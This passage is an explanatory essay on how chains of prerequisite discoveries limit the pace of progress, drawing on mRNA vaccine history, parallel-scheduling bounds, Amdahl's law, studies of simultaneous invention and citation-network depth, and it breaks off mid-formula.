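# Serial Dependence of Discoveries and the Depth of the Technology Tree

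## What it means for one discovery to depend on another

Most discoveries build on earlier ones. The dependence is serial when nobody can reach one result until someone has reached another. The two results must then come one after the other, however many people are free to work on them. A long chain of such results sets a minimum time for a field to reach a distant one. Historians of science and technology have traced many of these chains. In the 1960s and 1970s, computer scientists worked out how much time many processors can save on a job whose parts must run in order. Their arithmetic applies to researchers with few changes, and forecasts of AI-driven progress have to account for it.

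The phrase "technology tree" comes from games. In the 1980 board game *Civilization*, and more famously in Sid Meier's 1991 video game, players research one technology to unlock the next. Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who has been assembling a historical version that runs from stone tools to robotaxis, explains in his Asterisk magazine essay *The Universal Tech Tree* that the exact name for the structure is a directed acyclic graph. "Directed" means that every link runs from the earlier technology to the later one. "Acyclic" means that no path along the links leads back to its starting point, so nothing is its own prerequisite. An invention can also have several direct prerequisites, so the structure is not strictly a tree.

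### Seven discoveries behind a vaccine

A dependency graph is a diagram of results in which an arrow runs from each prerequisite to whatever needs it. A prerequisite is a result, tool or skill that must exist before anyone can reach another result by a given route. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 make a convenient example, because the Nobel Prize's *Discoveries concerning nucleoside base modifications* (2023), the scientific background to that year's medicine prize, sets out their ancestry in some detail. Seven of the results in it form this graph:

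| Result | Direct prerequisites |
|---|---|
| Biologists identify messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries instructions from DNA to the cell's protein-making machinery (around 1960) | None in this graph |
| Biologists find simple RNA-making enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria (by the early 1980s) | None in this graph |
| Researchers make mRNA in quantity in the test tube (about 1984) | Identified mRNA; the viral enzymes |
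| Researchers carry mRNA into cells inside liposomes, small fatty bubbles (1978) | Identified mRNA |
| Lipid nanoparticles carry mRNA safely into the living body | Liposome delivery |
| Chemically modified bases stop test-tube mRNA from setting off inflammation (2005) | Test-tube mRNA |
| mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 (2020) | Lipid nanoparticles; modified bases |

The depth of a graph is the number of steps in its longest chain of prerequisites. Here it is four: identified mRNA, test-tube mRNA, modified bases, vaccine. The delivery branch, through liposomes and nanoparticles, is equally long. The width is the largest number of results that people could work on at the same time, which here is two. If every step took one year, one team would need seven years for the whole graph, two teams would need four, and adding a third team would save no time.

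The critical path is the chain whose steps take the most time in total, and it sets the shortest possible completion time. Because some steps take longer than others, it may not be the chain with the most steps. For example, three slow clinical trials in a row can take longer than ten quick proofs.

Publication dates are a poor guide to how long the steps took. Twenty-one years separate test-tube mRNA from the modified-base result, but chemists had known pseudouridine, one of the modified bases, since 1951. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, who made the 2005 discovery, had noticed earlier that their mRNA activated immune cells, but at first they thought this was an advantage. Some of the twenty-one years was spent on work, some was lost to this misreading, and some to neglect of a molecule that most people thought too unstable for medicine.

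Drawing the graph also takes judgement. The one above leaves out the stabilised spike protein and the sequence of the virus's genome, both of which the vaccines needed, and it treats decades of work on nanoparticles as one step. Splitting that step into three would give a greater depth for the same history. Fortier-Dubois's rule of thumb is that a technology with its own Wikipedia page should probably have its own place in the graph, but any such rule is partly arbitrary, and a figure for depth means little without the rule used to produce it. The length of the critical path in years is less sensitive to how steps are divided, since splitting a six-year step into three two-year steps leaves the total at six.

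### Four reasons for the wait

An arrow from A to B can stand for four different relations, and some of them hold B back much more firmly than others.

The simplest way for discovery B to depend on discovery A is for B's proof or design to contain A. The mRNA Covid vaccines consist of mRNA with modified bases inside lipid nanoparticles, and their design requires both ingredients. Alex Mesoudi's *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2011) gives the example of James Watt's separate condenser, which modified the existing Newcomen steam engine. Mathematics has many such cases. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, a review of definitions of that term, cites the four colour conjecture, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. Mathematicians approached it through a series of partial solutions,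 each of which improved on the one before.

Inspiration is a looser kind of dependence, in which B contains no trace of A but nobody would have thought of B without A. In 1874 the astronomer Pierre Janssen, who wanted pictures of Venus crossing the Sun, borrowed the revolving mechanism of the Colt revolver for a camera. Janssen's device inspired Étienne-Jules Marey's "photographic gun", which probably inspired the movie camera that Thomas Edison and William Dickson built in 1891. Similarly, the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns from punched cards, inspired Charles Babbage's calculating engines. It is hard to believe that cinema would have been impossible without revolvers, but the revolver raised the chance that someone would have the idea by a certain date. One definition in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* is loose enough to include this, since it counts a dependency wherever the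 presence of one element affects the likelihood of another. Such a link makes the expected wait longer but sets no minimum. It also matters less when more people are thinking about a problem, because one of them is more likely to reach the idea by another route.

B may also require an instrument or a material that A supplies. Adhesive tape, invented in 1930, enabled physicists to extract graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004. Weather forecasting had to wait for the telegraph because messages carried by land or sea travelled too slowly to keep ahead of the weather they described. This relation differs from use because A is not part of the theory behind B, but B can still depend on A just as strictly.

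Finally, people have to learn A before they can work on B. Mesoudi compared the British mathematics curriculum with the history of mathematics and found the same order in both. Children learn arithmetic, which Babylonian scholars developed around 2000 BC, at five to seven. They learn algebra at eleven to fourteen, and calculus and mechanics, which date from the late 1680s, at sixteen to eighteen. Students reach measure theory, which dates from the turn of the twentieth century, at twenty-two at the earliest. The other three kinds of wait end for everyone once somebody has made A, but every new researcher has to go through this one, and it seems to be getting longer. Mesoudi reports that the economist Benjamin Jones analyzed 294 prize-winning scientists and notable inventors and found that the age of peak achievement rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000. Jones attributed the rise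 to longer training, and Nobel laureates received their doctorates about four years later at the end of the century than at the start.

But learning can take a shorter path than discovery did. Schoolchildren skip the Babylonian base-60 number system and most other detours. Colleagues can also divide the learning between them. Karikó was an RNA biochemist, while Weissman was an immunologist who knew how to culture the relevant immune cells and measure their activation. Each needed to learn only enough of the other's field for them to work together.

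Historical accounts rarely keep these relations apart. Fortier-Dubois recorded a link wherever a source described one invention as an improvement, evolution, application or consequence of another, so the revolver's link to the camera counts for as much as the Newcomen engine's link to Watt's. The resulting map has over 1,550 technologies and some 1,700 links, little more than one link each, though most real devices have several prerequisites. The longest path through such a map could therefore be too long because it includes links of inspiration, or too short because prerequisites are missing. Histories of science can be similarly ambiguous. *The History and Future of Basic and Translational Cell-Free DNA Research* lists work that was important for finding the double helix, including Erwin Chargaff's rule about the proportions of DNA's bases, X-ray studies of the bases themselves and Rosalind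 Franklin's X-ray image of DNA. Calling work important for a discovery is a weaker claim than saying the discovery was impossible without it, and only the stronger claim justifies treating the link as a strict dependency.

### More than one way to a result

So far every prerequisite has been necessary, but often B needs only A1 *or* A2. Scheduling researchers call these AND and OR constraints. Under an AND constraint, a job waits for all its predecessors, and under an OR constraint it waits for at least one (Möhring, Skutella and Stork, 1999, *Forcing Relations for AND/OR Precedence Constraints*).

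Vaccines show both kinds of dependence. An mRNA vaccine needs both mRNA and a means of delivering it. A vaccine of any kind against a new virus needs only one workable method, and by 2020 there were several. Manufacturers could weaken or inactivate the whole virus. They could make a single viral protein, as they had for the hepatitis B vaccine approved in 1986, or put the gene for one into a harmless carrier virus, as in an Ebola vaccine licensed in 2019. Carrier-virus vaccines against Covid-19 reached people on a large scale. Whether the 2005 discovery was a prerequisite therefore depends on whether the result in question is an mRNA vaccine as good as the ones we got or a vaccine of any kind.

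When the graph contains alternative routes to B, the earliest date for B by each route is the date of that route's latest prerequisite plus the time B takes from there. The earliest of these dates is the earliest possible date for B. Suppose B requires either A1, which takes nine years of work, or A2, which takes four, and then one more year. B is possible after five years. If people happened to go through A1, the historical record will contain a ten-year chain, and anyone who assumes that every recorded step was necessary will conclude that B takes ten years. A complete record of what happened therefore gives an upper limit on how long the chain had to be. A route that omits steps the known route needed is a shortcut, as the route through A2 is here.

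Researchers cannot see the finished graph while they are working. In the early 1990s, DNA vaccines seemed more promising than mRNA vaccines because DNA is more stable, but encouraging results in small animals did not carry over to humans. According to the Nobel Prize account, this is probably because DNA has to cross both the cell membrane and the nuclear membrane, while mRNA has to cross only the cell membrane. The field turned to carrier viruses, while a small group kept working on mRNA. When the best route is uncertain, extra researchers can save time by trying several at once. The bound that follows leaves out this benefit because it treats the graph as fixed.

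### How much time extra researchers can save

Let W be the total work in a graph, measured in researcher-years, C the length of the critical path in years, and p the number of researchers. Assume that one person works on each result and that nobody sits idle while some result is ready to start. Then the completion time T satisfies

max(W/p, C) ≤ T ≤ (W − C)/p + C.

The lower limit holds because p researchers do at most p researcher-years of work per year, so they need at least W/p years. They also cannot finish before all the work on the critical path is done.

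In *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974), the computer scientist Richard Brent proved the upper limit for operations of equal length. Suppose a job of W operations takes C rounds with unlimited processors, and round i contains sᵢ operations. With only p processors, round i takes sᵢ/p time units, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up adds at most (p − 1)/p per round, so all C rounds take at most W/p + C(p − 1)/p, which equals (W − C)/p + C.

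The same upper limit holds when research steps differ in length. Eight years earlier, the mathematician Ronald Graham had studied tasks of any duration in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (1966). He showed that there is always a single chain of tasks such that, whenever any worker is idle, another is busy with a task in that chain. If no chain task were running, some task would be ready and the idle worker would have started it. Workers can therefore be idle only while a chain task is running, which is for a total time of at most C. At most p − 1 workers can be idle at once, so total idle time is at most (p − 1)C. Adding the work W and dividing by p gives the same upper limit.

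Take a field with 1,000 results to find, each worth one researcher-year, and a longest chain of 20.

| Researchers | Speed of each step | Shortest possible time (years) | Longest possible time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | Normal | 100 | 118 |
| 50 | Normal | 20 | 39.6 |
| 500 | Normal | 20 | 22.0 |
| 5,000 | Normal | 20 | 20.2 |
| 5,000 | Ten times faster | 2 | 2.02 |

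The first 50 researchers cut the time from 1,000 years to between 20 and 40. Increasing their number to 5,000 at best halves the remaining time. (With 5,000 researchers and only 1,000 results, a researcher is always available, so the work takes exactly 20 years; the extra 0.2 is slack in the formula.) Making every step ten times faster, however, cuts the 5,000 researchers' time to about two years. Parallel speedup is the gain from more people working at once, and serial speedup is the gain from making each step faster. Parallel speedup can never exceed W/C, which is 50 in this field, and 50 researchers already achieve at least half of that.

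Good planning gains only a limited amount over simply keeping people busy. Lecture notes from Stony Brook University prove a rougher version of the bound, W/p + C, by counting time steps. In each step, either everyone is busy, which can happen at most W/p times, or every ready task is under way and the longest remaining chain gets one step shorter, which can happen at most C times. No schedule can take less time than W/p or C, so a group that starts ready tasks whenever someone is free finishes within twice the best possible time.

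Graham mainly studied a problem with keeping workers busy. Adding workers, shortening tasks or removing constraints can each make the whole job take longer, because the change alters who does which task and a crucial task can start late. When a group grows from n to n′ workers, the time can rise by a factor of up to 1 + (n − 1)/n′, so going from ten workers to twenty could add 45 per cent in the worst case. A better order of priorities always removes the harm, as Graham noted, but someone has to know what that order is.

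The model can make large groups look faster than they are, because Brent ignored the time that processors spend passing results to each other, which for researchers means writing, reading and being believed. It can also make them look too slow, because it assigns each result to one person and so doesn't let colleagues share a step. Where they can share it, the step is really a small graph of its own, and the critical path is shorter than it looked.

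### Amdahl's law

The last row of the table assumed that every part of every step became ten times faster. Usually some part will not. If a fraction f of the original time benefits from a speedup of s, and the rest stays as it was, the overall gain is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If a tenth of the time cannot shrink, perhaps because cells grow at a fixed rate, speeding up the other nine tenths by a factor of 10 gives an overall gain of 5.3. A factor of 100 gives 9.2, and a factor of 1,000 gives 9.9. As s increases without limit, the gain approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − f), which is 10 here. In the field with the twenty-step chain, 5,000 researchers would need 3.8 years with the tenfold improvement instead of two, and they would still need two years if thought were instantaneous.

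The formula is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, although Amdahl (1967) contains no equations. Amdahl observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions computers executed went on managing data, that this share had barely changed in ten years, and that the work seemed inherently sequential. He thought special-purpose machines might halve the share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third. On those figures, parallel hardware could raise output five to seven times at most, and Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

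Computer engineers have since put machines with enormous numbers of processors to good use. This is consistent with Amdahl's argument because people with bigger machines run bigger problems. As Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out in a 2007 note printed beside the reissue of Amdahl's paper, the sequential share becomes negligible when the problem grows with the machine. The same is true of research if there is enough work to do in parallel. Over twenty years, 5,000 researchers could complete up to 100,000 results of one researcher-year each, a hundred times the original list, but the last result in the twenty-step chain would still arrive in year twenty.

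## Simultaneous and overdue inventions as evidence on prerequisites

The twenty-year minimum in that example holds only if each result in the chain had to wait for the one before. History happened only once, so the order of events doesn't show which results had to wait for earlier ones, but timing offers some evidence. If several people independently reach a result soon after its prerequisites exist, the lack of those prerequisites probably delayed it. If nobody reaches a result for centuries after everything needed is available, something else caused the delay.

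### The argument from simultaneous discovery

Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent for the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle independently invented the jet engine in the 1930s. Sociologists call such cases multiples. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected more than 260 multiples.

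Merton drew on discoveries made independently by more than one person to propose that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so the ones made only once are what need explaining. The University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* reproduces the passage. Part of his evidence was that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again.

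*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) gives a more careful version, in which a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. The second condition matters for how fast science can go because more researchers can shorten the wait for somebody to notice a problem and solve it, but not the wait for a prerequisite that takes a fixed time to make. Merton also admitted that historians usually know who succeeded but seldom know how many others tried and failed, so nobody could say how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely within a given time.

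### How common multiples are

A list of multiple discoveries cannot give their rate, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) instead checked the roughly 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. For 105 of them, or 55 per cent, he found at least one other plausible description of the idea or serious attempt to build it. For 72, or 38 per cent, more than one inventor succeeded or came close. Neither share changed much across the period or between kinds of invention, though the rate of successes may have dipped in the twentieth century. Both shares are high, but well below what the legal scholar Mark Lemley claims in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, which is that teams working independently invent almost every significant technology at nearly the same time.

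Ordinary research papers have far fewer multiples. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts to count them:

- Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966, and 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent.
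- Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the Protein Data Bank, where structural biologists deposit their results confidentially before publication. Two or more teams had independently worked out the same or a closely related structure in 2.9 per cent of cases.
- Painter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, looked for technical words that were new to that field and that later papers went on using. More than one paper introduced the word in the same year for 197 of 3,488 words, or 5.6 per cent. This is probably too high, since one author may have written both papers.

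The figure for patents is much lower. Until 2013, the US patent office held a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. It issued 1,329 decisions in these proceedings between 1998 and 2014, equal to about 0.02 per cent of successful applications.

Differences in importance probably explain most of the gap between Potter's 38 per cent and these figures. Hill and Stein used only facts available beforehand to predict how many citations each protein structure would attract, and found that the promising proteins drew many more teams. The most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that the trunk of the technology tree is robust, meaning that someone else would have supplied most of it, but that the twigs are not. He worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people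 look for them. Potter replies that his list includes some of these ideas, such as electrical induction, and still has a high rate of multiples, but he considers this weak evidence because he did not separate them from the rest.

### What chance alone would produce

Multiples can also arise when discovery is largely a matter of luck. Suppose that many people might make a given discovery, that each has a small chance of succeeding within some period, and that they work independently. Let m be the average number of successes per possible discovery. The number of people who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k successes is

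mᵏe^(−m) / k!

So nobody makes the discovery with probability e^(−m), and exactly one person makes it with probability m·e^(−m). Among the discoveries that somebody makes, the share that more than one person makes is therefore

1 − m·e^(−m) / (1 − e^(−m)).

| Average successes per possible discovery (m) | Nobody makes it | One person makes it | Several people make it | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
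|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 (matches the protein structures) | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 0.9 (matches Potter's inventions) | 41% | 37% | 23% | 38% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

If m were the same for every invention, a rate of multiples as high as Potter's would be compatible with people missing two fifths of the inventions open to them in the same period. They might still make those inventions later, so the model implies delay rather than permanent loss.

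The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested this model in the 1970s. He reported in *Abstracts 1-199* that the Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in how many people shared each discovery on Merton's list and on Ogburn and Thomas's. He inferred that a large proportion of possible discoveries fail completely, and that the lists miss many multiples, especially those with only a few contributors. In a second study, of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, chance was the best explanation, followed by the spirit of the times and then individual genius.

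The good fit is less informative about missed discoveries than it looks, because nobody can list discoveries that nobody made. Six later simulations with different assumptions about luck and communication all produced the same spread of multiples but differed in how many possible discoveries went unmade. Suppose, for example, that 4.4 per cent of possible discoveries are prominent enough to have an m of 3, and the rest have an m of 0.06. Multiples again make up 38 per cent of the discoveries made, but people now miss 90 per cent of all possible discoveries, though only 5 per cent of the prominent ones. Potter's figure is as consistent with this mix as with a single m of 0.9.

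The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how long a discovery takes once its prerequisites exist. Clancy calculates that if there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year that somebody publishes an idea its first author dropped, the idea has a 54 to 67 per cent chance of still being unpublished after twenty years. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, as it might be for an important idea, the chance that it is still unpublished falls to 12 per cent. The average wait is 33 to 50 years in the first case and 10 years in the second. Doubling the number of people independently looking would roughly halve either wait, so parallel work can shorten delays of this kind.

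### Science in separate halves

Kevin Kelly concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that a convincing proof of inevitability would require rerunning history and getting the same result. Wars have come closest to this by cutting scientists off from each other. During the First World War, citations to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent relative to their pre-war share. Scientists on both sides had started with the same published knowledge, so if prerequisites fixed what came next, they should have kept producing similar work. Instead, the titles of their papers grew less alike each year until the fighting stopped.

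The Cold War separation lasted much longer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. In about 1990, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. But as Clancy notes, the reunion had no clear effect on the overall quality of American mathematics. The most important ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or mathematicians on both sides may have found them separately. Both episodes suggest that many results are available for decades before anyone finds them, though this may not be true of the results on which most later work depends.

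### Whether the discoveries were really the same

Counting multiples also requires deciding whether two discoveries are the same. Gustaf de Laval invented a steam turbine in 1882, and Charles Parsons invented a different type in 1884. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued that the supposed co-discoverers of the conservation of energy had found various experimental and conceptual elements, which scientists soon combined into the theory. Michaël Bikard of the business school INSEAD searched for pairs of biomedical papers that other authors habitually cite together in the same parenthesis, and found 10,927 pairs that seem to report the same discovery. He told INSEAD Knowledge that some of these "paper twins" are more identical than others.

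Whether an invention counts as a multiple depends on how finely one describes it. Historians have listed 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, but far fewer people made a bulb that was practical to use. A broad description therefore produces more multiples than a narrow one and makes the invention look more inevitable. For measuring the depth of a chain, two versions of an invention are alternative prerequisites if the next step could have used either. The chain then did not have to pass through one particular version.

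It can also be hard to tell whether two inventions were independent. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanising rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how it had been treated. Potter tried to exclude derivative work like Hancock's, but admits that he will have got some cases wrong.

### Inventions that came late

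The bicycle is a well-known puzzle because it is simple and needs no scientific theory, yet the modern design dates only from 1885. Karl von Drais built a two-wheeler in 1817 that the rider propelled by pushing against the ground. Although it covered nearly 16 kilometres in little more than an hour, faster than a typical horse-drawn carriage, pedals took decades to follow.

One explanation for why practical bicycles came so late is that they needed better materials. Jason Crawford (2019) lists several that improved during the nineteenth century, including cheap steel, hollow metal tubes, wire-spoked wheels and vulcanised rubber, which dates from 1839. Crawford thinks these may have been necessary for a cheap, practical bicycle, but that people could have experimented without them. He points out that a frame can be wooden, a wheel can have a metal rim, and a belt or treadle can replace the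 chain. The lack of better materials therefore doesn't explain why hardly anyone had built even a bad bicycle earlier.

Weak demand may also have delayed the bicycle. According to IEEE Spectrum, Drais's machine was heavy and clumsy, and there were few hard roads to ride it on. Without such roads, inventors had less reason to keep improving it. Perhaps very few people were trying, too. Drais had already worked on human-powered vehicles for years, and if only a handful of others were doing the same, the chance model would predict a long wait even if every material was available.

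Failed attempts are better evidence of a missing prerequisite than a late ingredient identified in hindsight, because such an ingredient can nearly always be found. When Bell Labs came to patent the transistor in 1948, it discovered that the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had patented a similar device in 1926. Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of the time, so the delay was due to the materials rather than the idea. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, when Cyrus McCormick first operated his. Such a long run of failures suggests that the problem was hard or that some ingredient was missing.

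The hourglass looks more like a real case of neglect. The Egyptians had water clocks, which work on a similar principle, at least 3,500 years ago, and glassblowing is about 2,000 years old. But the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans invented the mechanical clock. Earlier hourglasses may not have survived, and people who owned water clocks may not have wanted another timer. If neither explanation holds, the hourglass was possible for about thirteen centuries before anyone made one, and a chain that includes those centuries greatly overstates how long its steps had to take.

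### What a map of all technologies can add

Étienne Fortier-Dubois came across the hourglass while building his historical technology tree. In principle, such a tree could replace a few anecdotes with a systematic test that measures the time between each technology and its latest prerequisite. Short gaps throughout would suggest that prerequisites determine when inventions appear, while long gaps would point to overdue inventions.

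*Historical Tech Tree* (Stephen Downes, 2025) reports that the tree had grown to 1,919 technologies and 2,239 links by July 2025. That is still only about 1.2 recorded prerequisites per technology. One early user complained that the gas turbine appeared to depend on no previous technology. If the tree omits the prerequisite that arrived last, the measured gap between the last prerequisite and the invention is too long, and the invention wrongly looks overdue. Links that record only inspiration cause the opposite error, because an inspiration can arrive after all the necessary prerequisites, which makes the measured gap too short.

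Fortier-Dubois's inclusion rules also affect the result. In Asterisk, he defines a technology as knowledge that people intentionally create for a practical purpose and put into physical form. He collected the entries by hand, mostly from Wikipedia, and normally shows only the first of several independent inventions, so the tree cannot be used to count multiples. He does show separate versions when they had different consequences, as with the three or four independent inventions of writing.

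He dates each technology by its first practical version, but which version that was is often debatable. The Soviet scientist Oleg Losev had a working light-emitting diode in 1927, two American companies reinvented the device in 1962, and Hewlett-Packard produced the first practical displays in 1968. Dating the diode to 1968 instead of 1927 lengthens the apparent wait for it by 41 years and shortens the wait for anything that followed from it by as much.

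## Measuring chains of scientific papers

Étienne Fortier-Dubois had to collect the links in his technology tree by hand. Scientists have already recorded millions of links in the reference lists of their papers. Drawing an arrow from each cited paper to the paper that cites it produces a graph with the same form as a dependency graph. Some of the arrows may not represent real prerequisites, but the graph is large enough to estimate the depth of a whole field.

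Citation records need some cleaning first, because a dependency graph cannot contain loops and citations sometimes form them, as when two groups cite each other's unpublished drafts. Clough and Evans (2014), in *What is the dimension of citation space?*, found that fewer than 1 per cent of the citations in their collections pointed to a later paper, and dropped them. Vladimir Batagelj, in *Efficient Algorithms for Citation Network Analysis*, describes ways to lose less information, such as merging all the papers in a loop into a single item, or inventing a preprint for each of them and having the papers cite the preprints.

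### Finding the longest chain

Suppose a field consists of five papers, published in alphabetical order.

| Paper | Papers it cites | Papers in the longest chain ending here | Citations left after transitive reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1 | None |
| B | A | 2 | A |
| C | A | 2 | A |
| D | A, B | 3 | B |
| E | A, B, C, D | 4 | C, D |

We fill in the third column from the oldest paper forwards. A paper with no references gets a 1, and every other paper gets one more than the highest number among the papers it cites. E cites D, which has a 3, so E gets a 4. The depth of this field is therefore four, and the longest chain is A, B, D, E. *Understanding Main Path Analysis* (Price and Evans, 2025) points out that the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of papers plus the number of citations, because the method uses each citation only once. Network researchers usually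 count the links in a chain instead of the papers, so they would give this chain a length of three. The lengths below are in links.

Running the same calculation backwards from E gives the longest chain that passes through each paper. For C, that chain is A, C, E, which is one link shorter than the longest chain overall, so C has one step of slack.

The shortest route between two papers is much less informative. E cites A directly, so the two are one link apart, but E still had to come after D if it depended on D. Evans, Calmon and Vasiliauskaite use their own article, *The Longest Path in the Price Model* (2019), as an example. It cites a 1965 paper by Derek de Solla Price, a pioneer in the study of citations, but most of what they took from that paper had reached them through later work, including a textbook. Shortest routes do set a lower limit on depth. The shortest route between one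 pair of papers in the ACM network, a large collection of computing research, has 32 links (*Information Diffusion in Computer Science Citation Networks*, 2009), so the longest chain in that collection must have at least 32.

The longest chain is an extreme, however. Price and Evans simulated networks of 50,002 papers and found that the longest chain from the first paper to the last averaged 438 links. Moving at random from each paper to one that cited it took about 97 links, and the shortest route took 64. Many chains also tie for longest, so a program that reports only one picks it arbitrarily. Price and Evans recommend listing every paper on any of the longest chains. They found no advantage in main path analysis, an older method that favours links lying on many routes.

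### Removing redundant citations

E's citation of A adds nothing to the order of events in the example, because E also cites B, which cites A. Transitive reduction removes every such link by checking, one link at a time, whether a longer route joins the same two papers. If the graph has no loops, the order of checking does not affect the result. Here the reduction deletes D's citation of A and E's citations of A and B, leaving five of the eight links.

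Clough, Gollings and colleagues (2014), in *Transitive reduction of citation networks*, applied this to three large collections:

| Collection | Documents | Links before | Links after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String theory papers, 1992–2003 | 27,383 | 351,237 | 62,257 | 82% |
| US Supreme Court judgements, 1754–2002 | 25,376 | 216,198 | 59,032 | 73% |
| US patents, 1975–1999 | 3,764,094 | 16,510,997 | 13,996,169 | 15% |

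The difference between patents and papers probably comes from people's reasons for citing. An inventor must cite earlier patents that limit what the new patent can claim, and one patent is enough to show that an idea already existed. Physicists cite the classic paper as well as the recent work that builds on it, and judges cite many precedents to support a conclusion.

One string theory paper kept only three of its 1,641 citations after reduction, because the other 1,638 citing papers also led back to it through one of those three. Another paper, a long review of the same area, went from 806 citations to 77. Vasiliauskaite and Evans (2018), in *Diversity from the Topology of Citation Networks*, tested what the surviving citations measure by sorting papers into topics according to the words in their abstracts. Among the string theory papers, the number of topics that cited a paper correlated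 at 0.82 to 0.91 with its citations after reduction, but at only 0.37 to 0.43 with its original count. A paper that keeps many citations has therefore been useful to groups that do not build on each other. It is not necessarily a prerequisite for much, since people in many areas cite a good review.

Transitive reduction removes most of the links between physics papers, but it never shortens the longest chain. It deletes a link from X to Y only if a longer route also leads from X to Y through at least one other paper. If the deleted link were part of the longest chain, replacing it with that route would produce an even longer chain, which is impossible. Every link in the longest chain therefore survives, and the string theory collection has the same depth with 62,257 links after reduction as with 351,237 before.

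Redundant citations don't lengthen the longest chain. This answers a common objection to measuring depth from citations, which is that authors copy references they haven't read. Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury estimated from the way misprints spread through reference lists that authors had not read the cited paper in about 78 per cent of cases. In their model, an author reads one recent paper, cites it, and copies older references from its list. The copied references are always redundant, because the author also cites the paper they came from, so they can make a paper look influential without lengthening the longest chain. Reduction removed roughly 80 per cent of links, and Clough and colleagues regard the similarity between the two figures as strong evidence that most of the remaining citations are to papers the authors had read. This overstates the evidence, because they also say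 that the reduction must have deleted some citations that people did read and use.

### The dimension of a field

Two fields with the same number of papers can have very different depths. In one, nearly every paper may build on the one before, while in the other many groups work separately. Clough and Evans measure this difference with a model from the physics of space-time. The model scatters points at random in space and time, and one point can affect another only if a signal from it could reach the other without travelling faster than light. For papers, distance in space stands for difference in topic. The model's dimension, D, is the number of dimensions of space plus one for time, so a field with D = 1 has no separate topics and its papers form a single line.

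In this model, the number of papers N between an early paper and a late one grows as the length L of the longest chain between them raised to the power D. So

L = c × N^(1/D),

where c is a constant that depends on the model. The formula also provides a way to estimate D. Find the middle of the longest chain and count the papers that lie between the early paper and this midpoint. As this interval is half as long, it should hold N/2^D papers. If 400 papers lie between the two ends and about 100 lie in each half, D is 2. If each half holds only 50, D is 3.

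Clough and Evans also estimated D from the share of paper pairs that a chain connects, which falls as D rises. The two methods gave similar estimates for large groups of physics papers.

| Collection | Estimated dimension | Growth in papers that doubles the longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| String theory | 2 | 4 times |
| Particle physics | 3 | 8 times |
| Quantum physics | 3 | 8 times |
| Astrophysics | 3.5 | 11 times |
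| US patents | 5 | 32 times |

The estimates for individual groups of papers varied a lot, and the patent figure depends on a few large groups. Clough and Evans claim only that D usefully describes how narrow or broad a field is, not that citations really have the geometry of space-time.

For 10,000 papers, N^(1/D) is 100 when D is 2 and about 22 when D is 3, but the length of the longest chain is roughly this number multiplied by a constant. In simulations by Price and Evans with D = 2, the longest chain averaged 136 links among 5,002 papers and 438 among 50,002. Both averages are close to 2√N, so the longest chain among 10,000 papers would have about 200 links. If the constant is also about 2 when D is 3, it would have about 43 links.

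If every paper takes the same amount of work, researchers working in parallel can speed up a field by at most a factor equal to the number of papers divided by the length of the longest chain. For 10,000 papers, that factor is about 50 when D is 2 and about 230 when D is 3. A broad field can therefore use many more researchers than a narrow one of the same size.

### Chains in Price's model

Price proposed a different model of how citations accumulate, in which chains grow far more slowly. Papers appear one at a time, and each cites m earlier ones. With probability p, the author chooses a paper with a chance proportional to the citations it already has. Otherwise the author chooses any earlier paper at random.

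Evans and colleagues worked out the length of a chain that is easy to follow, in which one starts from the latest paper and always steps back to its most recent reference. Suppose the papers are numbered in order and a step leads from paper t to paper s. When both numbers are large, the probability that all m references have numbers of s or less is about (s/t)^(m(1−p)). It follows that each step lowers the logarithm of the paper's number by 1/(m(1−p)) on average. Getting from paper N back to the first one therefore takes about

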